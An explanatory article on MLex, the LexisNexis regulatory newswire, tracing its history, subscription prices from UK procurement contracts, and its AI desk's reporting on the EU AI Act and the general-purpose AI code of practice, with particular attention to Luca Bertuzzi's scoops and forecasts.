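# MLex and its reporting on the EU AI Act and other AI rules

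## What MLex is, who pays for it and how others see its reporting

MLex is a subscription news service on regulation, antitrust and litigation. Robert McLeod and Duncan Lumsden, journalists who covered EU regulation, founded it in Brussels in 2005. Since 2015 it has belonged to LexisNexis Legal & Professional, a division of the information group RELX. Its readers are mostly lawyers, companies and public authorities. In December 2024 it launched a separate service on artificial intelligence, whose coverage includes the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI.

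### From antitrust newswire to LexisNexis division

McLeod joined Bloomberg News in 1993 and rose to bureau chief in Belgium. In an interview with Roush (2016), *McLeod on how MLex sets itself apart*, he traced the idea for MLex to 2004, when newspapers were starting to lose advertising income to the internet. By his account, they responded by sacking their most expensive journalists, the business and regulatory reporters, who had to be well paid because the work was hard and boring. The papers then asked agencies such as Bloomberg and Reuters to fill the space, and the agencies simplified their copy for general readers. McLeod thought lawyers and companies would still pay for the detail. He recalled quarrelling with a Bloomberg managing editor who wanted to cut a confidential point of procedure from a story and told him to start his own news agency if he didn't like it. Building the MLex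 website cost $5,000.

A founder told this story eleven years later, and it makes the product look good. But the quarrel does explain what MLex sells, which is reporting on points of procedure that matter a great deal to the people in a case and to hardly anyone else.

According to MLex's history, the founders aimed it at Brussels antitrust lawyers and began by covering merger reviews, cartels and some trade stories. About nine in ten firms turned it down at first, by both of the accounts McLeod has given. He told Dewey B Strategic, a blog on legal information, that he filed the first story on 7 July 2005, and that four US law firms agreed to subscribe for the first year while 45 firms said no. He told Roush that MLex launched on 1 September 2005 and that five of 50 firms in the UK and Belgium signed up. The accounts may partly fit together if the four were European offices of US firms.

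The next crisis came in 2008, when the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers set off a financial crash and, McLeod said, 40 percent of MLex's subscribers went bust. MLex raised money and began covering financial services and telecoms. It opened in the United States in 2011, in Brazil, China and Hong Kong in 2013, and in Korea, Japan and Indonesia in 2015. On 28 July 2015, LexisNexis (2015) announced that it was buying the company, at a price neither side disclosed. Roush (2015) reported in *LexisNexis buys regulatory news wire MLex* that MLex then had about 60 journalists and was growing by 20 to 35 percent a year. McLeod said he sold because MLex's marketing and IT budgets were "rounding errors" next to those of LexisNexis.

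According to the interview with Dewey B Strategic, from about early 2017, MLex had 85 reporters in 15 bureaus and more than 800 subscribing law firms and corporations. MLex now advertises more than 70 journalists, 15 bureaus, over 100 articles a day and over 27,000 newsletter subscribers. In August 2026 MLex's *Editorial Team* listed 74 people, including editors and researchers. The newsroom has therefore probably shrunk a little since 2017, although it has taken on new subjects such as AI.

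### What a subscriber gets

MLex divides its coverage into sections, such as antitrust, trade, data privacy and AI, each with its own page and daily email newsletter. LexisNexis' *MLex User Guide* lists three types of article. An "Insight" is a specialist news story, and a "Comment" is a longer piece of analysis. An "Official Statement" is a document by someone else, such as a Commission press release, to which MLex adds a summary. The label is worth checking before relying on an article, since a Comment may include a reporter's forecast and an Official Statement may contain no original reporting.

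Subscribers can't rearrange the newsletters, but they can save a search (by company, country, industry or topic) and have MLex email them new matches in real time, daily or weekly. For longer disputes, MLex has case files, which put its articles and the source documents on one investigation, lawsuit or law into a single timeline and list the companies and authorities involved, and sometimes the lawyers on each side. For non-subscribers, the *Artificial Intelligence* case file on the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models opens with three sentences of background, followed by an offer of a 14-day free trial.

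McLeod told Roush that everything MLex does is off the record and that it quotes no one. Its reporters decide for themselves what the issue is. Officials presumably talk more freely off the record, but readers can't judge how reliable a source is if they can't identify it. Often the only way to check an MLex scoop is to wait for the official text.

### Who pays, and how much

In 2016, McLeod said, law firms made up about 60 percent of subscribers and corporations about 20 percent. Governments, which he stressed were paying subscribers, accounted for more than 10 percent. An undated LexisNexis brochure, *MLex for Corporations*, lists 24,000 users and more than 50 regulators. According to LexisNexis' *Why MLex?*, 94 percent of the top 50 global law firms use the service.

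MLex has no public price list, only a form for requesting a quote. "It's not cheap," McLeod told Roush, adding that MLex was sometimes an organisation's biggest investment in antitrust information. Some of the prices clients pay are public because UK agencies publish their contracts. Three notices on the government's register, Contracts Finder (2018), Contracts Finder (2021) and Contracts Finder (2024), cover the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK competition law. A fourth, Contracts Finder (2025), covers the communications regulator Ofcom.

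| Buyer | Term | Total | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMA | April 2018 to March 2021 | £55,008 | £18,336 |
| CMA | April 2021 to March 2024 | £87,532 | £29,177 |
| CMA | April 2024 to March 2026 | £67,523 | £33,762 |
| Ofcom | November 2022 to October 2025 | £64,188 | £21,396 |

The CMA's yearly bill rose by 84 percent from the first contract to the third. MLex may not have raised its prices by as much, because clients can buy different amounts of the service. For example, the US Department of Justice's procurement notice *MLex Global Antitrust* (2017) was for a single module on antitrust in Asia. It is unclear what a small company or a charity would pay.

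The contracts are also some of the better evidence of what readers think of MLex. LexisNexis publishes plenty of praise, including a remark from the European Consumer Organisation on how useful the case files are for reconstructing the history of a policy, but it chooses which testimonials to print. The CMA bought MLex three times in a row, and Ofcom's *C20252550 Information Management-MLex subscription* (2026) records a new three-year contract. All four contracts in the table were direct awards without competing bids. That could mean the agencies saw no substitute, although UK rules allow direct awards for any purchase this small.

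### The AI Act and its closed negotiations

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 with rules that get stricter as the risk of a system's use rises. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. The law therefore has two fairly separate parts. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, it regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

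Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers and began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

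High-risk systems are AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, or in regulated products, such as medical devices. Their providers have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment and monitor it after sale. The EU postponed these rules through the AI omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 and Parliament approved in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

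| Rules | Start date in the 2024 law | Start date after the AI omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on practices such as manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
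| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of most EU laws in closed-door negotiations called trilogues, and outsiders mostly learn what happened from reporters. When one trilogue on postponing the AI Act collapsed in 2026, Pieter Haeck of POLITICO reported that the negotiators had parted after hours of talks, unable to agree on machinery and medical devices, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* recounts. Medical device makers had an obvious interest in hearing that quickly.

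The Commission's internal drafts are valuable for a similar reason. A company that sees a text while it is still a draft can lobby for changes or start planning. In February 2026, for example, a firm selling hiring software had duties due to start in August. The Commission had just missed its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and a proposal to postpone the whole regime was pending. Whether the firm should spend money on compliance that spring depended on what officials intended, which they had not yet said publicly. But a leaked draft can change, so an accurate report of it may still turn out to be a poor guide to the law.

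### How the reporting reaches people who do not pay

The headline and opening lines of most MLex articles are free, and sometimes they include the main fact. In July 2025, for example, anyone could read on a public MLex page that a former Russian banker had reached a deferred-prosecution deal with US authorities, and that the case against him had unravelled in the preceding months. Other openings break off mid-sentence.

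Reporters also share some of their work for free. Luca Bertuzzi, who led MLex's European AI coverage until spring 2026, used social media to post short summaries of his articles with links. In one post he wrote that the Commission was planning a crisis protocol for online services and guidance on the use of AI in elections. Readers without a subscription could learn about these plans from the post, but little about their terms.

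Law firms pass on much more. On 17 February 2026 Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a free fortnightly digest, gave the substance of a paywalled MLex report of 11 February about an internal Commission document on priorities for the AI Act. The digest describes five measures that the Commission meant to advance, with target dates for most of them. One was the procedure for fining providers of general-purpose models, due in the second quarter of 2026. It also lists six measures that the Commission was likely to put off, among them a standard method for measuring the energy used in training. The text credits only "press", and MLex's name appears at the end, in a link with a warning that it requires a subscription.

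The EU AI Act Newsletter probably has the widest reach of these channels, at least among people who follow this law. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sends it out free every two weeks. A page on the institute's website, Uuk (2021), *The AI Act*, listed more than 40,000 subscribers in 2026, compared with the 27,000 that MLex claims for all its newsletters combined. An issue from November 2024 (The EU AI Act Newsletter, 2024) credits Bertuzzi and MLex for a report on how Italy planned to apply the law. The newsletter also uses other outlets' reporting. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarised a story from POLITICO's subscription service, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised one from the Financial Times. General newspapers occasionally draw on MLex too; the Guardian credited it in November 2025.

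### The argument over the paywall

One objection to all this is that laws bind everyone, and people have the best chance of influencing them while the text is still open. If the negotiations are closed and the best accounts of them cost tens of thousands of pounds a year, large companies and their lawyers can react first, while small firms, charities and ordinary citizens find out later. The Committee to Protect Journalists noted in *Balancing Act* that citizens and civil society often accuse the EU of being complex and opaque, and Investigate Europe's *The EU's new norm* described growing criticism in 2026 that Brussels was becoming less transparent. Neither was about MLex, but LexisNexis's own sales pitch, *Why MLex?*, lends the objection some support by inviting customers to "act on what others are still yet to learn".

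The reply is in McLeod's account of 2004, when general newspapers had stopped paying for specialist regulatory reporters. Someone else had to pay for them, and "quality journalism is not cheap", as he told Roush. On this view, without a paywalled story about a draft there would often be no story, and only officials and the lobbyists who know them would see the draft. A subscription service at least lets more people learn about it, and the digests and newsletters reach more still.

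The reply seems right about who pays for the reporting, and the Simmons & Simmons digest shows that detailed findings do reach people without a subscription. It is weaker on timing, because six days could matter a lot to someone trying to change a draft before a meeting that week, even if they matter little to someone who wants to understand the AI Act. The retelling is also selective, since law firms choose what interests their clients and the Future of Life Institute has its own view of which AI rules matter. When nobody retells an article, non-subscribers can read only its headline and first few lines.

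## How MLex built its AI desk, and Luca Bertuzzi's time there

MLex began building a team of AI reporters in 2024. Its most important hire for covering the AI Act was Luca Bertuzzi, who came from Euractiv, a Brussels news site on EU policy.

### Covering the closed negotiations at Euractiv

Bertuzzi became an editor at Euractiv in April 2021, the same month the Commission proposed the AI Act. According to his MLex biography, he ran a team of four technology reporters in Brussels, Paris and Berlin.

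By December 2023, when Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the law, many specialists were following the talks through his articles. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called him "a window into the process". The show notes for *Luca Bertuzzi on the Making of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an episode of Canadian law professor Michael Geist's podcast Law Bytes, said he was widely regarded as the leading source on the negotiations. Both were introducing him as a podcast guest, so some flattery is to be expected. It probably means more that the IAPP also relied on him in its news reports for dates and national governments' positions.

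Bertuzzi made his biggest disclosure on 22 January 2024, when he published the final text of the AI Act online. Officials had prepared it in the weeks since the December agreement and had sent it to national governments the previous afternoon, a Sunday. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, the document ran to 892 pages in four columns: the Commission's original proposal, Parliament's negotiating position, the Council's, and the compromise. He said he had taken "the rather unprecedented decision to publish the final text" because of the "massive public attention" to the law.

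Later events bore out Bertuzzi's reporting. The week before, he had reported that officials needed to finish the text by 22 January so that the member states' ambassadors could adopt it on 2 February. The Council's Belgian presidency officially shared the text with governments on 26 January, according to the law firm Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024). All 27 member states endorsed it on 2 February, according to the law firm White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online*.

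White & Case also went through the leaked text article by article for its clients. It highlighted the computing threshold for general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The firm's lawyers noticed that the leaked text set the maximum fine for supplying incorrect information at 1 percent of a company's turnover, while the figure in the Council's December press release was 1.5 percent.

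Reading 892 pages in a hurry risked mistakes, though. On the day of the leak, the IAPP's research director, Joe Jones, said that the duties for high-risk systems would start only after 36 months, which had attracted little attention in December. White & Case read the clause more narrowly, applying the 36 months to high-risk systems in products and the general 24-month period to the others. The 2024 law matched White & Case's reading.

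Bertuzzi may not deserve all the credit, since the text might well have come out without him. Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the European Parliament, posted a cleaner version of 258 pages shortly after he posted his. But he went first, and presumably someone with access to the document had trusted him with it. He also published it for free. His next employer charges for this kind of detail, and some readers who had followed the AI Act through his articles must have lost access to most of them when he moved.

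### The hire and the new service

Kait Bolongaro, then MLex's managing editor for Europe, announced Bertuzzi's appointment as senior AI correspondent in a June 2024 note to staff, which the business journalism site Talking Biz News published. He was to lead MLex's AI coverage in Europe and play "a senior role" in guiding it worldwide. He would report to Bolongaro, as part of a European technology team under Matthew Newman, MLex's global chief correspondent. Bolongaro wrote that Bertuzzi had been "consistently ahead of the competition" on the AI Act for two years, and mentioned an award he had won for that work. An employer's welcome note is hardly neutral, but it shows that MLex was hiring him largely for his record on the AI Act.

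On 20 December 2024, LexisNexis (2024) announced MLex Artificial Intelligence, together with a sister service on intellectual property. The AI service covers AI legislation and litigation, and collects stories on antitrust, mergers, consumer protection, data privacy, cybersecurity and product liability where AI is involved. Putting these together is sensible for customers, because a company that trains a chatbot on text from the web could face a privacy regulator, a copyright suit and the AI Act over the same model, and its lawyers can follow all three in one place.

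LexisNexis put Newman and Mike Swift in charge, and both had worked on privacy before AI. Swift was chief internet reporter at the San Jose Mercury News and now coordinates MLex's global coverage of data, privacy and cybersecurity. Newman was spokesman for Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, when the Commission proposed its overhaul of data protection law in January 2012, so he knows firsthand how the Commission presents a law. He joined MLex three months after the proposal.

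In the announcement, Swift called the AI service MLex's "biggest and most ambitious expansion" in 12 years of reporting on digital regulation. He said the company was "both global and granular" and covered "every battle, not just who won the war". These are marketing claims, and LexisNexis gave no number of reporters or articles to support them. The announcement doesn't mention Bertuzzi, perhaps because LexisNexis issued it from New York and wrote it mainly for American lawyers.

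The "global" part, at least, is accurate. In mid-December 2025 the front page of MLex's AI section listed 16 articles. Six were about the United States and three about the AI Act. The other seven covered France, Germany, the UK, South Korea, China (twice) and the antitrust cases over Meta's treatment of rival chatbots on WhatsApp. Some had only a loose connection to AI, such as one on a British parliamentary inquiry into addictive online platforms.

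Bertuzzi wrote all three AI Act stories. Several of the other authors normally cover other subjects, such as Nicholas Hirst, who covers EU competition, and Inbar Preiss and Melissa Ritti, who cover intellectual property. The AI service therefore seems to combine the work of a few AI specialists with stories from other desks that touch on AI.

The overlap is greatest with the data privacy and security desk, as the staff list that MLex had online in August 2026 makes plain.

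| Reporter | Base | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choonsik Yoo | Seoul | AI in South Korea |
| Olivia Wang | Shanghai | Data privacy and security, AI, future mobility |
| Maria Dinzeo | San Francisco | Data privacy and security |
| Madeline Hughes | Washington | Data privacy and security |
| Imogen Howse | London | Data privacy and security |
| Sara Brandstätter | Brussels | Data privacy and security |

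Yoo, who spent nearly 30 years at Reuters, is the only one of the six who works mainly on AI, although Dinzeo and Howse reported on AI policy in earlier jobs. Newman's subjects include AI, data protection, telecoms and cybersecurity. The list has nobody in Brussels who works mainly on AI, but it leaves out Masha Borak, who had been writing about the AI Act for MLex since July.

### Outside the EU: South Korea and the United States

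Yoo's reporting on South Korea's AI Basic Act is a good test of MLex's coverage outside Europe, because the official outcome is known. The law combines support for the AI industry with basic duties on safety, transparency and user protection, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Companies had to wait for the government to spell out those duties in an enforcement decree.

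South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT had planned to release a draft decree for the country's AI law by the end of June 2025 but did not produce the 34-provision draft until 8 September, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. MLex's *South Korea publishes draft of AI law's decree for public comments* reported that the ministry later gave the public 40 days to comment.

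On 24 December, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted and bring it into force with the law on 22 January 2026. The ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties but had promised flexible enforcement and "a temporary suspension of fines for serious violations". Yoo added that public comments had focused on definitions, transparency, safety duties and "high-impact" AI systems. All of this is in the free opening of the article.

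The International Trade Administration confirms that the law and the decree took effect on 22 January, so Yoo was right about the date. He was also right that fines would be delayed, since the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* refers to a one-year grace period under the decree.

None of this was a scoop. The ministry made its announcement the day Yoo wrote, and MLex covered the ministry's statement separately in *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon*. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* had already reported in September that fines would be delayed and companies would get a period of guidance first. The refusal to suspend the duties was newer and more useful. A foreign company could learn from Yoo's first paragraph that it had to comply from January, even though it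 was unlikely to be fined for a while.

The free text was less helpful on the fines. Yoo didn't specify how long the "temporary" suspension would last or whether it also covered minor violations. South Korea has since amended the law, and the government has approved a revised decree to go with it, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act*. A company that planned around the December version would have to check the revised one.

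MLex's American coverage in the same month contained more opinion. On 12 December 2025, Emma Whitford wrote in a Comment for MLex that President Trump had no authority to override state AI laws outright, so states could still push back against his new executive order targeting them. In another Comment that day, Amy Miller wrote that the order made an exception for data centres. She called this good news for state legislators, many of whom were trying to deal with the rising costs of the building boom. Both pieces could help a company decide whether it still had to prepare for a state law, but they are legal judgements, and the free text cuts off before most of the reasoning.

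### The departures of 2026

Bertuzzi had risen to chief AI correspondent by the time he left. On 31 March 2026, *MLex's Bertuzzi departing for Euronews* (Roush, 2026) reported that he was joining the broadcaster Euronews as chief political correspondent. "This was not an easy choice," Bertuzzi wrote on LinkedIn, where he called AI one of the most consequential topics of our time.

He kept working at MLex for at least another month. On 29 April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments* that talks on the AI omnibus had failed after 12 hours. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, published by the privacy association IAPP, relied on Bertuzzi for both the time the talks broke down (around 2 am) and the dispute that caused the breakdown.

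His latest known MLex article is a Comment published the next day, *AI Act amendments show limits of EU digital simplification agenda* (Bertuzzi, 2026). When the negotiators did reach a deal, early on 7 May, Newman (2026) reported it that morning in *AI developers, users see EU agreement on AI Act changes*. Bertuzzi's exact last day is unclear, but he had probably stopped covering the AI Act for MLex by then, since it would be odd for MLex to give the biggest AI story of the spring to someone else while he was still there.

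Borak was covering the subject by 24 July, when *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported the end of a five-week consultation on which systems count as high-risk. A week later, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) previewed the AI Office's new powers, which include accessing general-purpose models and restricting their availability on the market. She wrote that the office would probably begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. In August, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says* (Borak, 2026) reported remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

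Judging by their free openings, these three articles start from public events, whereas Bertuzzi often started from closed-door meetings. This difference is not enough to conclude that MLex had lost its access, because three articles are a small sample and there were no more trilogues on the omnibus to report after it was adopted in June. A fairer comparison will be possible when the next closed negotiation on AI rules takes place.

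At Euronews, Bertuzzi now writes about EU politics in general, including enlargement and the Commission president's annual speech. He still sometimes covers technology. One story, which draws on a leaked draft, describes a plan to bar under-15s from social media unless their parents consent. The draft also includes safety rules for AI chatbots.

Cynthia Kroet, who had led the technology team at Euronews, returned to MLex in December 2025 to run its trade and energy team. She could also have been an obvious successor to Bertuzzi, having covered technology policy at MLex from 2018 to 2022.

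Bolongaro was next to leave. Roush (2026) reported her departure from a team of 30 journalists in Brussels and London on 30 August, in *MLex ME Bolongaaro departs for new opportunity*. Two days later, in *Capitol Forum hires Bolongaro as senior editor*, Roush (2026) reported that she would cover mergers for The Capitol Forum, which competes with MLex on that subject. In five months MLex had lost both its lead reporter on European AI rules and the editor he reported to. Newman, who ran the technology team that Bertuzzi joined in 2024, was still on the staff list that August.

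## Case: reporting on the code of practice for general-purpose AI

Luca Bertuzzi had been at MLex for only a few months when work on the code of practice began, and he covered it from the first questionnaire to the list of signatories. The code is a useful test of his reporting because the Commission published three drafts and the final text, so readers can check much of what he wrote against them.

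### What the code is for and who wrote it

The code's three chapters offer model providers practical ways to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter helps providers set up a policy that complies with EU copyright law. Both chapters are for all providers. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm, such as making it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons.

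A provider that doesn't sign the code must show in another way that it complies with the law. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not immunity. Following the code creates no legal presumption of compliance, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a March 2025 Q&A, though the AI Office may take it into account when setting fines.

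Thirteen independent experts in computer science, AI governance and law led the four working groups and wrote the text, drawing on comments from about 1,000 participants. According to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, civil society groups wanted stricter and more detailed obligations. Industry experts, about a fifth of the participants, objected that these were unfeasible or went beyond the law.

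The experts released drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The AI Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it only on 10 July. In *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, blamed the delay on stakeholders who had pushed back against the code.

### Reports on the drafts

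Bertuzzi's early stories relied on documents. *Draft EU code for AI model providers delayed to mid-November* (Bertuzzi, 2024), published on 17 October 2024, cited an email from the Commission to participants, which MLex had seen. The Commission wanted more time to process the responses to its consultation. It had also asked participants to confirm that they were taking part, which Bertuzzi suggested might be a way to reduce their number. If so, it had little effect, since the Commission still counted about 1,000 participants the following March.

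Two weeks later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers quizzed ahead of EU code of practice's first draft* (2024) reported on a questionnaire to companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. The questions, which MLex had also seen, were about what the companies were doing, or could do, that might help to apply the AI Act's rules. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) credits a public consultation and a workshop with model providers, but doesn't mention a questionnaire.

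The free opening therefore adds a detail to the official record: companies could describe their own practices before the experts wrote the first draft. This may have been sensible, because the experts needed to know what was technically feasible, but it could also have kept the code close to what companies were already doing. Non-subscribers can't judge which, because they can't see the questions.

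The next story was vaguer about its source. On 13 December, *Tensions seen in EU code for AI model developers* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the second draft had gone to the Commission's legal department, saying only that "MLex has learned" this. The source could have been a document, an official or one of the participants. The free text mentions tensions and possible trade-offs but doesn't describe them, so a non-subscriber would have learned more about them from CSIS.

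The third draft, by contrast, was public, so anyone could check Bertuzzi's account of it. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission described the copyright section as containing the core measures of the second draft "in a simplified and clearer form". The same day, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI copyright measures further diluted in EU code of practice* that the experts had removed a requirement to verify the copyright compliance of third-party datasets, limited the possibility of lodging complaints, and made the commitments proportionate to a provider's size. "Diluted" is a judgement, but all three changes made compliance easier for at least some providers, and someone who relied on the Commission's announcement would have missed them.

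On 24 June 2025, *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a new version of the safety rules, which companies had already received. This version broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. It kept outside evaluators for models but set conditions for using internal teams instead. The Commission published the final code 16 days later. The article's free text doesn't show whether MLex had the draft or only a description of it.

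Many of these stories also contained forecasts of when the next document would appear. The last two forecasts in the table come from LexisNexis' *EU AI Act GPAI Code of Practice Finalised* (2025), a summary for lawyers that draws on MLex's reporting. They concern the guidelines on key concepts and the template for the summary of training data, both of which the Commission had meant to publish with the code.

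| Date of report | Forecast | Basis in the free text | Actual date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 October 2024 | First draft in mid-November | Commission email seen by MLex | 14 November |
| 13 December 2024 | Second draft the following week | "MLex has learned" | 19 December |
| 24 June 2025 | Final code in early July | None | 10 July |
| 11 July 2025 | Guidelines perhaps the following week | "MLex understands" | 18 July |
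| 11 July 2025 | Template perhaps not ready by 2 August | "MLex understands" | Before 2 August |

Four of the five forecasts were right. The fifth, a hedged warning, was too pessimistic. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, from Malta's data protection authority, shows that the template came out before the rules took effect. Short-term forecasts like these are fairly easy for a reporter with good contacts, and the Commission sometimes announced delays itself. Agence Europe's *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025), for example, took its news from the Commission's website. Still, the record suggests that claims introduced with vague phrases like "MLex understands" were usually based on reliable information.

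### The grace period and the list of signatories

In July 2025 the Commission needed companies to sign the code. Bertuzzi explained why in a free interview with Jahangir (2025), *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*. Brussels had begun to worry that its technology laws were holding Europe back, and signatures from the big developers would help show that the AI Act did not obstruct innovation. He said the Commission had therefore used private meetings to offer signatories a grace period, and had admitted this only after "press revelations".

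On 22 July, Bertuzzi (2025) went further in *What a grace period for AI companies means*, writing that the Commission had at first denied that the grace period existed, while internal documents and private meetings confirmed it. In a statement quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the AI Office eventually said that signatories that did not carry out every commitment immediately would not be in breach and that it would regard them as "acting in good faith". The grace period was therefore real, but the earlier denial is harder to check, at least from the free text of Bertuzzi's article, which doesn't quote it. Bertuzzi also speculated that the offer "might have helped" to win over OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI.

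The value of the grace period is unclear, since the Commission couldn't fine any company until August 2026, whether or not it had signed. Bertuzzi said in the interview that companies that refused would make themselves targets, because the Commission could start gathering information on them and open a full investigation as soon as its powers began.

He also discussed whether companies might sign only parts of the code. He called this the Commission's "last card", because all the key developers might then opt out of the same part, such as copyright, and leave it meaningless. The Commission allowed partial signing within days. On 18 July, MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported that signatories could now opt out of specific chapters, but that Meta had still refused to sign. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* for Euronews, reported that Meta's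 global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 1 August, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, that the Commission had formally confirmed the code. He wrote that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had "signed on" and that Meta had declined. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in a copy from 4 August, lists 26 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and has to prove in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

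MLex's free text groups xAI with the full signatories, so a publisher checking whether xAI had accepted the copyright measures would have wrongly concluded that it had. Bertuzzi may have clarified this later in the article, but the publisher could have found the answer in one sentence of the Commission's free list.

The same article said signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission was more cautious, saying it may look favourably on a company's commitments, depending on the circumstances. By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21 full signatories. Eight little-known ones had dropped off and three had joined, including the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The large developers that had signed all stayed, xAI had still signed only one chapter, and Meta had still not signed.

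### The comment of March 2025

Bertuzzi's most useful article on the code for non-subscribers may be *EU AI Act's staggered timeframe might be more fiction than reality* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which needed no inside source. Writing on 7 March 2025, he argued that the rules for general-purpose models would be "toothless until August 2026" and asked why everyone was in such a rush to finish the code.

The argument depends on the dates in Article 113 of the AI Act, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The law applies from 2 August 2026 unless the article gives another date. Chapter V, which contains the duties of model providers, applies from 2 August 2025. But the Commission's powers to supervise those providers are in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 91* shows for the power to request documents. Article 113 gives no earlier date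 for Chapter IX, so those powers apply from August 2026. The power to fine model providers is also delayed, because the chapter on penalties started in August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which gives the Commission that power.

For a year, then, a company releasing a new model had duties, but the Commission couldn't force it to hand over documents or fine it for failing to comply. Bertuzzi saw a related problem with the bans on certain AI uses, which had applied since February 2025. He thought enforcing them might have to rely largely on national laws, with privacy regulators stepping in.

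The main argument is correct, as the text of the law shows, but it was less obvious at the time than it looks now. In its questions and answers of late March 2025, the European Commission listed its powers over model providers and said the providers' duties would begin in August 2025, but gave no date for the powers. By July it was telling companies plainly that its enforcement powers would begin on 2 August 2026, according to an announcement that EUbusiness carried. Bertuzzi covered the start of enforcement in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

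The gap mattered in spring 2026, when the Commission wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. OpenAI had offered access to its own new model, but Anthropic was slower. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the AI Office would make sure it got access in August "if needed". Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said requests for information and model access would become mandatory only then.

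"Toothless" was therefore a fair description of the Commission's formal powers. Bertuzzi's doubts about the rush are less convincing. The duties were binding from August 2025, even if nobody could enforce them, and companies that meant to comply needed to know how. The threat of later investigations, which Bertuzzi himself described in July, also gave companies less inclined to comply some reason to take the code seriously.

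### The AI Office and the companies

On 24 March 2026, a week before the news that he was leaving, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official was unhappy with the larger providers. The official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but that the larger ones were hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary of training data.

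The AI Office's public account is more positive. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a year of "technical compliance dialogues", in which the office received information from providers and helped them improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It also says that most of the relevant companies have signed the code and are implementing it.

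Both accounts could be true. The public account concerns the most advanced models and their risks, whereas the official was talking about general-purpose models more broadly and singled out training data. A company might be willing to discuss its safety tests while its lawyers said nothing about its training data. Bertuzzi had told Jahangir that even a summary of that data could expose a developer to lawsuits from rights holders and investigations by data protection authorities.

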